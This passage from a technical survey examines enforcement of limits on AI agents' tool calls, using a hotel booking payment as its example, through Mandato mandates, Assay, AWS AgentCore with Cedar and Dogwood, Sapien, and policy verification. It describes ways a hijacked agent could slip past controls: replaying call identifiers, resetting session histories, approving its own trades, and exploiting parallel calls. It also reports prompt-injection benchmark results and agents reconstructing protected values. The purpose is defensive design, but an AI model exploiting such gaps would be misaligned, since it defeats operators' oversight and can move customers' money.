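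### The counter behind the quota

The mandate's text and signature are the same at 10:05 as at 10:03. Someone who has only the mandate can confirm that the customer set a limit of 250 euros, but can't tell whether a7 has spent 0 or 240 of it. The proxy has to get the amount spent from a counter outside the token.

Racioppi puts quota counters in the database used by Mandato's decision service, because an agent that kept its own counter could present an old value. The decision therefore depends on the call, the mandate and the current count, although the paper's formula lists only the call and the chain of mandates.

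As with the booking's state, the decision service must check the total and record the new payment in a single step, or two simultaneous payments could together exceed the limit. Dakota, which sells payment services to software developers, warns in its documentation that looking up a mandate's remaining budget doesn't reserve it, so another payment can use the money before the caller acts on the answer.

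The limit is also weaker if two proxies accept the same mandate without sharing a counter, because a7 can then spend 250 euros through each. Racioppi lists conflicting quotas across organisations as one of the model's open questions.

Delegation creates the same problem within one organisation. If a7 could appoint two helpers, it could give each a mandate with a quota of 250 euros. Neither mandate would be broader than a7's own, but together the helpers could spend 500 euros. The earlier proof about narrowing covers individual requests, not their total. The proxy could count each payment against every mandate above it in the chain, so both helpers would draw on a7's 250 euros. Racioppi has left six design points open, including how quotas and delegation should interact.

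### A crash between approval and payment

If the proxy crashes during the 240-euro payment, the result depends on when it updates the counter. If it updates the counter and then crashes before calling the payment tool, the hotel hasn't been paid, but the proxy refuses a retry because that would bring the total to 480 euros. If it updates the counter only after the tool replies, a crash between the payment and the update leaves the total at 0, so a retry pays the hotel again. The paper doesn't specify the order or explain how to recognise a retry.

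Assay's *Mandate Evidence Specification v1* (2026) covers this case. Assay is a software project that also checks signed mandates on MCP calls, and its mandates can be limited to a single use. Each call has an identifier, which stays the same when the agent retries. Before forwarding a call, the proxy performs these steps in one database transaction:

1. If the database already contains the call's identifier, return the earlier receipt and leave the count unchanged.
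2. For a mandate that authorises a purchase, save its one-time number, or refuse the call if that number is already there.
3. Read how often agents have used the mandate.
4. Refuse the call if the mandate has no uses left.
5. Otherwise, add one to the count and save a receipt with the call's identifier.

The proxy calls the tool only after that. Assay's *ADR-017* (2026), a record of design decisions, explains that a log alone can't enforce single use because two parallel calls may both appear to be first. It also ranks guaranteeing single use above guaranteeing that the action runs.

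Suppose a7 sends its payment with the identifier `call-1`, and the proxy crashes after saving the receipt but before contacting the bank. When a7 retries with `call-1`, the proxy finds the receipt, leaves the use count at one and forwards the payment. A call with the identifier `call-2` fails because the mandate has no uses left.

If the bank had already paid when the proxy crashed, the retry would follow the same path and send the bank a second instruction. Assay's introductory guide, *Mandates*, describes the retry rule as "no double-charging", but the rule only prevents the database from counting two uses. The bank has to recognise the identifier to avoid paying twice. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, passing the identifier on to the tool.

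A hijacked agent could exploit the gap even if nothing crashes. If the agent chooses its own identifiers, it can send `call-1` ten times. The database records one use, but under the specification's rules the proxy forwards all ten calls. For payments, passing the identifier to the bank should be mandatory. The proxy could also save the tool's reply and return it on a retry, but it would have no reply to return if it crashed while waiting. KedgeFlow, in the OpenKedge series, blocks the retry in that situation until somebody finds out from the bank what happened.

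The unit tests published with Assay's code confirm the counting. Twenty calls with the same identifier count as one use, and a call with a second identifier on a single-use mandate fails. The tests run these calls one after another against a temporary in-memory database, so they don't test recovery from a crash.

### What the log can prove

Mandato's proxy logs every decision, including refusals. Each record contains the time, the call, the mandates that applied, the decision and the result of each constraint. The record for the refused 20 euros would show that every constraint on the arguments held, so the quota was probably the reason for the refusal.

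Each record also includes a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous record's hash:

```
hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ recordᵢ)
```

Here H is the hash function and ∥ joins the two pieces. If someone later changes 240 euros to 140 in an old record, its hash no longer matches the record, and correcting that hash means recalculating every hash after it.

The company that runs the proxy could do that recalculation, so Mandato sends a summary of the log to an outside timestamping service at regular intervals. The planned version would use a provider qualified under eIDAS, the EU's rules on electronic identity and signatures, which give such timestamps a legal presumption of integrity.

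Anyone can detect changes to records once the summary covering them has a timestamp, but the operator can rewrite them until then. With hourly summaries at 10:00 and 11:00, the company has 57 minutes to remove the 10:03 payment and rebuild the chain. Racioppi acknowledges this gap and suggests shortening the intervals or having a second party sign the log.

The paper also overstates what the log can prove when it says an auditor can verify the log's completeness without trusting the operator. The chain can't reveal a call that the proxy never recorded. Racioppi argues that the log is complete because every call passes through the proxy, but the auditor has to trust that the operator set up the servers that way. An outside record would be better evidence. *Cedulon* (2026), an Internet-Draft on auditing payments between agents, compares signed receipts with an extract from the payment system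 to find payments that lack a receipt. For booking 17, an auditor could compare Mandato's log with the company's bank statement.

To protect personal data, the log can store a hash of a sensitive argument instead of its value, and the company can reveal the value later if there is a dispute. The hash has to include a secret random number. Otherwise, anyone could work out a whole-euro amount between 1 and 250 by hashing all 250 possibilities and finding the match.

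### Implementation and tests

Racioppi describes Mandato as a system under construction and reports no test results. The specification, at version 0.6, has more than 170 numbered requirements, 22 use cases and a database design with at least 22 tables. Racioppi describes the milestones for a full demonstration but doesn't say how many the project has reached.

For `auto` decisions, Racioppi wants the proxy to add no more than 5% of a tool's median running time to 95% of calls, and will test this with mandates of 10, 100 and 1,000 grants. For a payment that takes one second, the limit would be 50 milliseconds, which should be easy to meet. For a two-millisecond database lookup, the proxy would have a tenth of a millisecond to check the mandate and write the log record, which will be much harder.

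The log must contain every call that reaches a tool, even when testers restart the proxy or shut down the decision service. Other planned tests measure how long an independent auditor needs to check a million records, how long people take to confirm a call and how often they abandon the request.

### Signed limits or a shared policy

If the customer disputes the 240-euro payment, a company using Mandato can produce a document in which the customer agreed to this payee and to a maximum of 250 euros, both per payment and in total. The signed limit also protects the customer, because it stays at 250 euros even if the company raises its general limit to 5,000.

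Outsiders can also check a signed limit without seeing the company's policies. AP2 uses signed limits for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. The user, or a trusted provider on their behalf, signs a mandate with constraints. The agent then signs a second mandate for the payment, and the verifier checks that this second mandate fits the constraints.

A signature makes changes to the text of a limit detectable, but the software still has to interpret and enforce the limit. AP2 defines the limits on a single payment in whole cents, yet the example on the same page has a maximum of 100.50. A program that expects cents would read a limit of 250, meant as euros, as 2.50 euros. Assay's specification includes a maximum value, but in version 3.9.1 the mandate record passed to the authorisation code has no field for it. That code can instead compare the order with a hash in the mandate,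 which fixes the exact total.

A separate policy is most useful when something changes suddenly. Suppose the company learns at 10:02 that an attacker has taken over the hotel's bank account, while 400 customers have live mandates that name the hotel as payee. One new `forbid` in Cedar stops all 400 payments, whereas with Mandato the company has to revoke 400 mandates or shut off the payment tool for everyone. The difference matters more for mandates that cover a week-long trip than for ten-minute mandates, which would soon expire anyway.

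Dakota keeps spending limits on its own service, where they can be changed without resetting the amount already spent. This makes corrections easier, but anyone who can amend the record can also raise the limit, so the customer needs separate evidence of what they originally agreed to.

A separate policy can also use facts that a mandate can't, such as whether the customer has cancelled. But if an attacker changes the supplier on record for booking 17, `supplier-only` allows payment to the attacker, while the signed mandate still requires the payee to be `marina`. The attacker can still redirect the payment if the payment tool looks up `marina` in a table of bank accounts that the attacker can edit, so the mandate should include the account number.

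For payments, it makes sense to use both a mandate and a policy. The customer's limits belong in the mandate, where the company can't raise them, and rules that may need to change for everyone belong in a policy. Assay already runs a local policy check before it checks the mandate. If both checks must pass, as in SOOS, the company can still block the hotel with one rule at 10:02.

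## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: Cedar at a tool gateway, and rules about earlier actions

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, lets a company enforce Cedar policies on its agents' tool calls without building its own enforcement component. Agents make their tool calls through a single address, the AgentCore gateway. The company stores its policies in a policy engine and attaches the engine to the gateway, which then checks each call before passing it on. Once an engine is attached, the gateway blocks every tool until a policy permits it, according to AWS's security blog. Amazon made this feature generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

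AgentCore is a finished product, unlike the drafts and prototypes described so far, but it gives Cedar less information about booking 17 than SOOS or OpenKedge does.

### From a tool call to a Cedar request

The gateway builds each Cedar request from the caller's OAuth token and the tool call. AWS's *Schema constraints* describes the mapping, shown here with invented values for the booking payment:

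| Part of the request | Source | Booking 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The token's `sub` claim | `AgentCore::OAuthUser::"hp-58"` |
| Tags on the principal | The token's claims, such as username, scope and role | `scope` is "booking:write" |
| Action | The tool's name | `AgentCore::Action::"Bookings___pay_booking"` |
| Resource | The gateway itself | `AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:...:gateway/bookings"` |
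| Context | The tool's arguments, under `input` | `booking` is "17", `amount` is 240, `payee` is "marina" |

Tags are named values that a policy checks for with `hasTag` and then reads with `getTag`. They are available only when callers log in through OAuth. If callers use AWS's own login system, the principal is an AWS identity without tags, and a policy can only match patterns in that identity's name.

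The gateway generates the Cedar schema from the list of tools that the MCP servers publish, and every policy has to fit that schema. This catches some mistakes early. For instance, AWS's pages write the action's name with two underscores in some examples and three in others. A policy with the wrong number would name an action that doesn't exist, so validation should reject it.

The schema also determines how a policy can compare amounts. If the payment tool declares its amount as an integer, Cedar gets a whole number and `<= 250` works. If the tool declares a "number" so that it can accept 240.50, Cedar gets a decimal, and the policy has to use `lessThanOrEqual` instead.

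When Cedar denies a call, the gateway doesn't forward it to the tool and logs the refusal, according to HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a tutorial by AWS staff. A company can also run its policies in `LOG_ONLY` mode, which records their decisions without blocking any calls.

### What the gateway knows about booking 17

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a rule that lets a user named John process refunds below 500 dollars. A similar rule for the booking payment would be:

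```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bookings___pay_booking",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:...:gateway/bookings"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("scope") &&
  principal.getTag("scope") like "*booking:write*" &&
  context.input.amount <= 250
};
```

This permits the payment of 240 euros and refuses one of 900. It also permits 240 euros for booking 18, because the token contains only a general scope and the agent writes the booking number itself. A Mandate JWT would name booking 17, agent a7, the permitted action and the permitted state. The OAuth token here identifies the customer but not the agent using it. AWS's example requests also send it as a bearer token, so anyone who steals a copy could use it.

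A company that controls its authorisation server can add some of what is missing. Because the gateway turns claims into tags, the server could issue a token for each job with a claim called `booking`, and the policy could replace the scope test with:

```
principal.hasTag("booking") &&
principal.getTag("booking") == context.input.booking
```

One policy then covers every job, and a misled agent can't use the token for booking 18. The same method doesn't work for a spending limit, because Cedar gives all tags on an entity type the same type. Usernames are text, so a limit of 250 would also arrive as text, which Cedar can't compare with a number.

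The booking's state is harder to supply because the resource is the gateway, not the booking, so there is no `resource.state` to read. According to the schema page, policies can read only `context.input`, although AWS's *Temporal policies* also mentions a clock at `context.system.now`. Neither contains PAYMENT_PENDING. If a7 pays at 10:03 and repeats the call at 10:04, the policy above permits both payments. To prevent the second, either the payment tool has to check the booking's state or the policy engine has to have a record of the first payment.

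### A rule about the past

Suppose the company wants agents to pay for a booking only once, and only after a person has approved it. Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so it can enforce this rule only if another program supplies the history.

The Cedar add-on for Strands Agents has a small version of this. According to Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, it puts the tool's arguments in `context.input` and data about the session's calls, including the toolkit's call counts, in `context.session`. The example limit requires these counts to be below five.

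The count goes up only after a call succeeds. It is 0 at the first call and 4 at the fifth, so the policy permits both. At the sixth it is 5, and the policy denies the call. The documented limit is therefore correct for calls made one after another. But if an agent requests ten payments together and the toolkit checks them all before any has finished, the count is 0 at every check and the policy permits all ten.

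A limit of one payment can also fail if the bank's reply gets lost, because the count may stay at 0 and the policy then permits a retry. The same can happen with a Mandato quota that the proxy updates only after the tool replies. The counter is per tool, so a successful payment for booking 17 would use up the allowance for booking 18.

### Dogwood: conditions on recorded events

Dogwood is Amazon's policy language that extends Cedar with conditions about earlier events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. An interpreter evaluates each condition about earlier events and puts the result in a context field. Cedar then makes the decision, and forbid policies still override permit policies.

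AgentCore records up to three kinds of event for a tool. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines them as:

- `request`, for each authorised call;
- `response`, when the tool returns successfully, with its output;
- `error`, when a policy denies the call or the tool fails.

For booking 17, suppose that the gateway also offers a tool called `approve_booking`, which asks a member of staff and returns the answer. The rule needs two policies:

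```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bookings___pay_booking",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:...:gateway/bookings"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"Bookings___approve_booking"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.booking: context.input.booking,
      input.amount: context.input.amount,
      output.approved: true
    }
};

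forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bookings___pay_booking",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:...:gateway/bookings"
)
when temporal {
  exists (n: Long).
    (count for (t: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"Bookings___pay_booking"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.booking: context.input.booking
        } && tp(t)))) == n
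    && n > 1
};
```

The permit requires an approval of the same booking and amount within the past hour. The forbid counts payment requests for this booking and blocks the call if there is more than one. The limit is `n > 1`, not `n > 0`, because the count includes the current request. The company also needs a plain permit for `approve_booking`, or the gateway will block the request for approval.

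| Time | Call | Approval found | Payment requests counted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | Pay 240 euros | No | 1 | Deny |
| 10:02 | Ask for approval, which a person gives | | | Allow |
| 10:03 | Pay 240 euros | Yes | 1 | Allow |
| 10:04 | Pay 240 euros | Yes | 2 | Deny |

The refused attempt at 10:01 leaves an error event, so it shouldn't use up the single payment.

#### Requests or responses

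AWS's own pattern for a one-time approval instead permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the latest approval. A new approval therefore allows another transfer, which suits a bank customer making several transfers but not a booking that someone should pay for only once.

That pattern is also vulnerable to parallel calls because it looks for responses. InfoQ reports an AWS example in which three transfers of 2,000 dollars arrive together under a cap of 5,000. A policy that adds up responses allows all three because none has completed yet, while one that adds up requests refuses the third. The tutorial notes that the policy engine handles only one authorisation at a time in each session, but this isn't enough to protect a rule about responses, because the engine can approve a second payment while the bank is still processing the first.

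The drawback of counting requests is that the agent can't retry in the same session for 24 hours, even if the bank rejects the payment at 10:03. For payments this is still the better way to fail, since somebody can check with the bank before starting again.

#### Sessions

Dogwood's history in AgentCore covers one session, and the calling application chooses the session's identifier. A caller can therefore reset any count by choosing a new identifier. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls is not a security control against a caller who does this.

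When the history is empty, the forbid policy for booking 17 stops applying because the record of the earlier payment is gone. The permit policy also stops applying, because the approval is gone, so the agent has to ask a person again. Losing the history therefore makes a rule fail open if it prohibits something after an earlier event, and fail closed if it requires an earlier event. A person who approves the second request without noticing the first payment would still let the agent pay twice.

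AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes some protection against tampering. The gateway ties each session to the caller's identity, so two customers who use the same session identifier get separate histories. If the agent runs on AgentCore's own runtime, Amazon passes the identifier between components in a signed token that lasts 15 minutes, and the agent can't change the identifier inside it. A gateway without authentication can't tell callers apart, and Amazon calls temporal policies on such a gateway advisory only.

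The safest arrangement is for code outside the agent's control to assign one session to each job. But histories aren't shared across AWS accounts or regions, so a hotel with its own gateway couldn't use them to check the travel company's approval.

When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, AgentCore ends all active sessions on that policy's engine, and the next request in each one fails. If someone had approved a customer's payment but the agent hadn't yet made it, the customer would have to wait for another approval.

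#### Errors in the tutorial's policies

The AWS tutorial that HKU SPACE republished applies Dogwood to an agent that trades shares for a private bank. The tutorial's requirements include a recent market price, a session total below $60,000, and a person's approval for any trade above $25,000. As printed, the policies don't enforce these requirements together, because each requirement is a separate permit.

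In Cedar and Dogwood, a request needs only one permit. If the agent checked the market price four seconds ago, the price policy permits a 30,000-dollar trade that nobody approved, or a trade that breaks the session's limit. To enforce every requirement, the bank should write each one as a forbid with the acceptable case in an `unless` clause, and add one general permit. Because one permit is enough, the travel company also has to delete its earlier scope-based permit before the approval rule for booking 17 will have any effect.

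Another policy in the tutorial is supposed to stop trading after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser, but it does the reverse. It permits trades *unless* the adviser was in contact during the last 15 minutes. By itself, this policy would refuse a trade three minutes after contact and permit one twenty minutes after.

The approval policy checks that the input to the approval tool had the status "approved". The caller writes a tool's input, so an agent with access to that tool could approve its own trade. The policy for booking 17 checks `output.approved` instead, but this helps only if the tool gets its answer from a person.

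#### Other limits

A condition can look back at most 24 hours. If a person approves the payment on Monday and the agent makes it on Wednesday, AgentCore will no longer have the approval. An entry in the booking's record would last, which is one advantage of the state machines in SOOS. AgentCore also allows only 25 temporal policies per engine and three temporal operators per policy.

*Tether* (2026), a paper on another history-tracking policy engine, points out that Dogwood can't extract part of an earlier command. It can only match a past field exactly or accept any value. If an agent paid for bookings through a general command line instead of a payment tool, the history would contain only whole commands, and a policy couldn't pick out the booking number. Dogwood also has no recursion, so following a confidential file through a series of copies requires a condition for each step.

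Using conditions on earlier actions also means losing one of Cedar's main advantages, because Cedar's analysis tools can't examine them. InfoQ reports that this is why Amazon made Dogwood a separate language. Amazon has since introduced Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to block agents' tool calls that break a company's rules (Pogorelec, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, 2 December 2026).

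Companies can use Dogwood without AgentCore, but the published interpreter is meant for testing. They would have to build their own reliable event log, with trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and a separate history for each customer.

### Sapien: a pattern for the whole task

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a policy engine developed mainly at Google. A Sapien policy lists the sequences of calls that a task may involve, and the engine accepts a call only if everything so far, including that call, fits the start of a permitted sequence. For booking 17, the policy could be:

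```
approve_booking(booking="17", amount=240)@approval
  . pay_booking(booking="17", payee="marina",
                amount=PREDICATE(approved_amount))

def approved_amount(amount):
    return approval.result["approved"] and amount == 240
```

The full stop means "then". `@approval` saves the first call and its result under that name, and the Python function uses the result to check the payment. The code assumes the approval tool returns a dictionary with an `approved` field.

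At the start, the agent can only ask for approval. If the person agrees, the agent can pay the hotel 240 euros. After that, the pattern has no more steps, so the engine refuses a second payment. If the person declines, the function returns false and the agent can't pay. It also can't ask again, because the pattern contains only one request for approval.

Other symbols allow a choice between calls (`+`), repetition (`*`) or two subtasks whose calls can be interleaved in any way (`||`). These can make a call ambiguous. Suppose one subtask is to forward an invoice, another is to answer Bob, and both begin with an email search. The agent's search could belong to either subtask, so the engine keeps both possibilities. It drops one when a later call fits only the other.

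A language model writes the policy at the start of each task. Its input includes the user's instruction and the tools' documentation, but no emails or web pages, so an attacker who controls only those can't influence the initial policy. For tasks that can't be planned this way, such as "do the jobs on my to-do list", the policy contains a gap that the model fills after the agent has read the list. Anyone who can edit the list can influence that part of the policy.

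This approach works when a customer asks an agent to pay for booking 17 after getting approval, but it doesn't suit a company-wide approval rule. If the customer just writes "pay for my trip", the prompt contains no instruction to require approval. Tiffany and colleagues recommend putting such confirmations in a separate policy after Sapien.

Parallel calls are a problem here too. One engine function checks a call without changing the engine's state, and another updates that state after the call returns. If the agent's program checks two payments before either returns, both fit the pattern. The paper describes an agent that avoids this by making one call at a time. To allow parallel calls, a builder would have to reserve the payment step when the engine approves the first call.

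### Signed evidence of approval

The agent can also present evidence of an earlier step, such as an approval. MAPL, the policy language in the paper *Authenticated Workflows*, requires signed evidence that the step occurred. An enforcement component can check this evidence without having observed the step.

The idea also works with plain Cedar. A member of staff could sign this record for booking 17, with invented field names:

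```
{
  "approval_id": "ap-3391",
  "approver": "staff-12",
  "action": "ProcessPayment",
  "booking": "17",
  "amount": 240,
  "expires": "2026-12-01T11:00:00Z"
}
```

The enforcement component would check the signature, the action, the expiry time and whether this person may approve payments. It would then put the booking and amount in the context, where a policy could use them:

```
forbid (
  principal,
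  action == Action::"ProcessPayment",
  resource is Booking
)
unless {
  context has approval &&
  context.approval.booking == resource &&
  context.approval.amount == context.amount
};
```

The agent can't forge the approval without the staff member's key, and starting a new session doesn't affect the approval. A component at another company, such as a hotel, could check the approval with only the public key.

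The signature can prove that a person approved the payment, but no document the agent carries can prove that the agent hasn't already paid, because the agent could withhold a signed receipt for the first payment. To enforce "only once", the component has to mark each approval as used, as KedgeFlow does with its allowances, or check the booking's state.

Millstone and colleagues hold the proposed call itself, so they don't need a separate approval record. Their component stores the call where the agent can't change it, and refuses it if no decision arrives in time. A system that later resumes the call has to tie the approval to every detail that matters to the policy, so that a person who approved 240 euros for the hotel releases exactly that payment.

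These methods keep the history in different places, which affects who could tamper with it:

| Method | Where the history is | Who could falsify or reset it | Two payments at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strands counter | The agent's saved session | Anyone who can edit or replace the session | Both can pass |
| Dogwood on AgentCore | Amazon's policy engine | The caller, by starting a new session, or a tool that returns false results | The second fails if the rule counts requests, but both can pass if it waits for responses |
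| Sapien | The engine beside the agent's program | Anyone who controls that program, or a tool that returns false results | Both can pass unless the program checks calls one at a time |
| Signed approval | A document the agent carries | Anyone with the approver's key, or the agent by leaving out a receipt | Both can pass unless the component saves used approvals in a single step |

For booking 17, the most dependable choice is to take the approval from a signed record or a recorded tool response and enforce "only once" through the booking's state. That state outlasts any session, and every agent working on the booking shares it.

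### How the limits perform against attacks

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two collections of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks involving office work, Slack, travel and banking. Toolathlon has 108 longer ones across 32 applications, with more than 600 tools. They compared Sapien with an agent that had no policy and with one that had a list of permitted tools, which a language model wrote for each task.

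The team assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely and could fool any language model that read untrusted text during the task. It then checked whether the policy left any way to achieve the attacker's goal, rather than measuring how often attackers fooled the agents. The team checked 949 combinations of task and attack on AgentDojo. Toolathlon has no attacks of its own, so the team wrote 212, including one that changes a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire.

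Two Google Gemini models and two Anthropic Claude models ran all the AgentDojo tasks. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the full Toolathlon set, because of the cost.

| | No policy | List of tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks ruled out | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon attacks ruled out | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Average time per AgentDojo task | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
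| Average time per Toolathlon task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

The ranges cover the four models. The zeros follow from the assumption that the attacker controls the agent, so they don't mean that an unprotected model would obey every planted instruction.

A list of allowed tools does much worse on Toolathlon because the attacks there use tools that the task needs. Similarly, a payment agent needs the payment tool, so the list can't stop it from paying the wrong account. Sapien can also check the payee.

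The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from remembering earlier calls. Unlike the list, Sapien also limits the arguments of each call and gives its model a second attempt to correct the policy. A stateless policy that limits arguments, such as an ordinary Cedar policy, would have been a more informative baseline.

Of the attacks that Sapien missed, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon involved the meaning of text. A fixed rule can check that a payment goes to the right account, but not whether a summary is truthful. On AgentDojo, 36% of the successful attacks shared a single goal, which only asked the agent to output a certain sentence. Sapien can't block these attacks because the agent doesn't call a tool. On Toolathlon, the other 16% came from policies that the model had written too loosely, for example by allowing changes anywhere in a folder when the task needed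 one file.

Sapien had little effect on ordinary work. Depending on the model, agents completed between one and five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than they did without a policy. On Toolathlon, the success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. Some failures came from rules based on wrong guesses about the data. For example, one policy used the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury".

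The main drawback is that Toolathlon tasks took about 24% longer than with no policy. Writing a policy took an average of 148 seconds per task, compared with 28 for a list of tools. Each fixed check then took less than a millisecond, but checks that used a language model took seconds. The policy also gave agents a rough plan, which reduced the number of steps by 19.9% on tasks that succeeded both with and without Sapien. A company that handles thousands of similar booking payments could avoid most of the delay by writing one policy in advance.

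When Sapien refuses a call, it gives the agent the failed rule, including its source code. On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refusals led to an allowed call, mostly because the refused call was the one the task required. This feedback would also help an attacker, although the team's test already gave the policy to the attacking model.

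The experiment by Millstone and colleagues, in which a Cedar proxy cut failures from 57.6% to 0.2%, measured what agents did. It included 20 tasks in which an attacker adapted to the agent's replies. Recorded calls and data determined whether a trial had failed, while language models judged whether the work was useful. The 95% confidence interval for the 41.2-point drop runs from 27.7 to 54.9 points. Useful and safe work rose by 21.8 points according to one judging model and 19.1 according to another, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge. The main drawback was that agents finished fewer tasks.

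The team did not evaluate rules about earlier events, running totals or lasting human approvals. The result therefore supports limits on single calls and the data they return, but provides no evidence about, for example, a rule that allows only one payment after approval.

Even with the proxy, four final answers contained an exact protected value that the proxy had never shown the agent. The agents had reconstructed it from other information. In another trial, an agent learned about hidden records from the number of rows a filtered search returned. An agent without permission to read a customer's health declaration might search for bookings with a particular condition and see whether booking 17 appears in the count. To prevent this, the company would have to restrict the search terms as well as the results.

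## Writing Cedar policies and checking that they say what was meant

Some of the sample policies described earlier, such as the AWS tutorial's rule about human advisers and Sato's rule for high-value payments, do the reverse of what their authors wanted. A policy engine enforces such rules as written. Cedar's validator doesn't help much, because it looks for faults such as misspelt attributes, not for well-formed rules that permit the wrong payments. Testing with sample requests catches more, but testers mostly try the cases they have already thought of.

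### Turning policies into formulas

Cedar's symbolic compiler translates a set of policies into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policies allow. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then either finds an allowed request or proves that none exists.

Take `pay-pending` and the safer version of `supplier-only`, which tests whether a payee is present. For a payment on a booking, let *team* mean that the principal is in the payment team, *s* the booking's state, *a* the amount, and *ok* that the payee is present and matches the supplier. The two policies together become:

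```
old = team ∧ s = "PAYMENT_PENDING" ∧ a ≤ 250 ∧ ok
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The first three parts come from the permit, and the last comes from the forbid, which blocks every payment that isn't *ok*. If the company added a second permit, the compiler would join it to the first with "or".

Questions about policies then become questions about formulas:

| Question | What the solver tries to make true |
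|---|---|
| Does the new set allow anything the old one refused? | new ∧ ¬old |
| Do the two sets disagree anywhere? | (new ∧ ¬old) ∨ (old ∧ ¬new) |
| Can this permit ever apply? | The permit's own scope and conditions |

If the solver finds no solution to the first formula, the new set grants nothing extra for any agent, booking or amount that fits the schema.

Solvers can run forever on some kinds of formula, especially those that begin "for every entity". Cedar's rule that no entity may be its own ancestor has this form. Cutler and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the rule with a finite list of constraints on particular entities. For the policies in their three example applications, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

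The Lean proof that the translation is correct was unfinished in 2024. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which announced the compiler's open-source release in 2025, describes the compiler as written in Lean, with finished proofs of soundness and completeness. Soundness means that if the analysis finds no violation, there is none. Completeness means that every violation it reports is a request the policies would allow. Such a request may still never occur in the company's data, since the solver considers every booking the schema permits.

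### Raising the limit and losing the state check

Suppose the company raises the payment limit to 500 euros, and the employee who rewrites `pay-pending` accidentally deletes the line that checks the booking's state. The condition is now just `context.amount <= 500`.

AWS's command-line tool compares two policy sets for each combination of principal type, action and resource type. It reports whether the new set is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning that each allows something the other refuses. Here it would report "more permissive". But it would report the same if the employee had changed only the limit, so this result would not show that anything else had changed.

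The formula shows why:

```
new ∧ ¬old = team ∧ ok ∧ a ≤ 500 ∧ (s ≠ "PAYMENT_PENDING" ∨ a > 250)
```

Either half of the bracketed condition is enough to satisfy it, and the solver has to find only one solution. That solution might be a payment of 300 euros on a pending booking, which is the change the company wanted.

The employee gets a more useful answer by comparing the new set with a boundary that shouldn't move when the limit does:

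```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"ProcessPayment",
  resource is Booking
)
when { resource.state == "PAYMENT_PENDING" };
```

The company never deploys this policy, which by itself would let anyone pay any amount. It uses the policy only to ask whether the real set allows any payment that the boundary refuses. Every solution is then a mistake. Cutler and colleagues describe how the analysis turns a solution into a concrete request, together with the entity data it depends on. For this comparison, the result could be:

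```
principal  Agent::"a7", a member of Team::"payment-agents"
action     Action::"ProcessPayment"
resource   Booking::"17"
             state:    "PAYMENT_PROCESSED"
             supplier: Supplier::"marina"
context    amount: 240
           payee:  Supplier::"marina"
```

This is the second payment for booking 17, which the old policy refused. A real solver returns any values that fit, so the state might be an empty string and the amount 0 or −100.

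The original `pay-pending` has another fault. It permits negative payments, such as −100, because they are less than 250. Comparing the old and new versions cannot reveal this fault because both permit negative payments, but checking against a boundary that requires an amount of at least 1 would reveal it.

Changes can also remove too much access. In AWS's example, one rule in a photo application lets people view their own photos and anyone's public photos. A developer splits it into two permits and adds a forbid for private photos. The comparison returns "less permissive" because the forbid also stops owners from seeing their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into the permit for public photos makes the two versions equivalent.

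The tool can also check a single policy set for permits that another permit makes redundant, permits with contradictory conditions, permits that a forbid always cancels, and actions that the set always denies. The last check would have caught the SOOS parent booking type that blocks payments for its subtypes. Like the validator, the tool misses the misspelt state "PAYMENT_PENDNG" unless the schema lists the possible states.

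### NVIDIA's OpenShell

An agent that works for hours may need permissions that nobody foresaw when it started. Someone then has to decide, perhaps many times a day, whether a proposed change to its policy grants too much. In *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, a post that NVIDIA's OpenShell team published in September, Watson (2026) treats these changes as a problem for a solver. The post introduces a containment query, which checks whether one policy allows everything that another allows, and explains how to encode OpenShell's full policy as formulas.

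In November, Raman gave three reasons for moving OpenShell to Cedar: comparing policies is decidable, Cedar is an open standard, and it offers a path to temporal policies, which are rules about the order or timing of actions. The point about decidable comparison follows from Watson's work. Cedar comes with a translation into logic that its developers have proved correct, so a team using it doesn't have to write and maintain one, as it would for a policy format it invented.

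The move was still under way when Raman wrote the post. In a June 2026 copy of NVIDIA's documentation, the engine inside the sandbox is Open Policy Agent, the general-purpose system that Cedar's developers compared with Cedar in their speed tests. Raman's post shows the same network policy in the older YAML format and in Cedar. It lists a prover and temporal policies as future work, so the automatic comparison that helped to justify the choice is still partly a plan.

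The first and third reasons may also conflict. Cedar's analysis tools can't examine Dogwood's conditions on earlier actions. If OpenShell's temporal policies work similarly, NVIDIA will have to extend the prover or accept that it covers only part of the policy.

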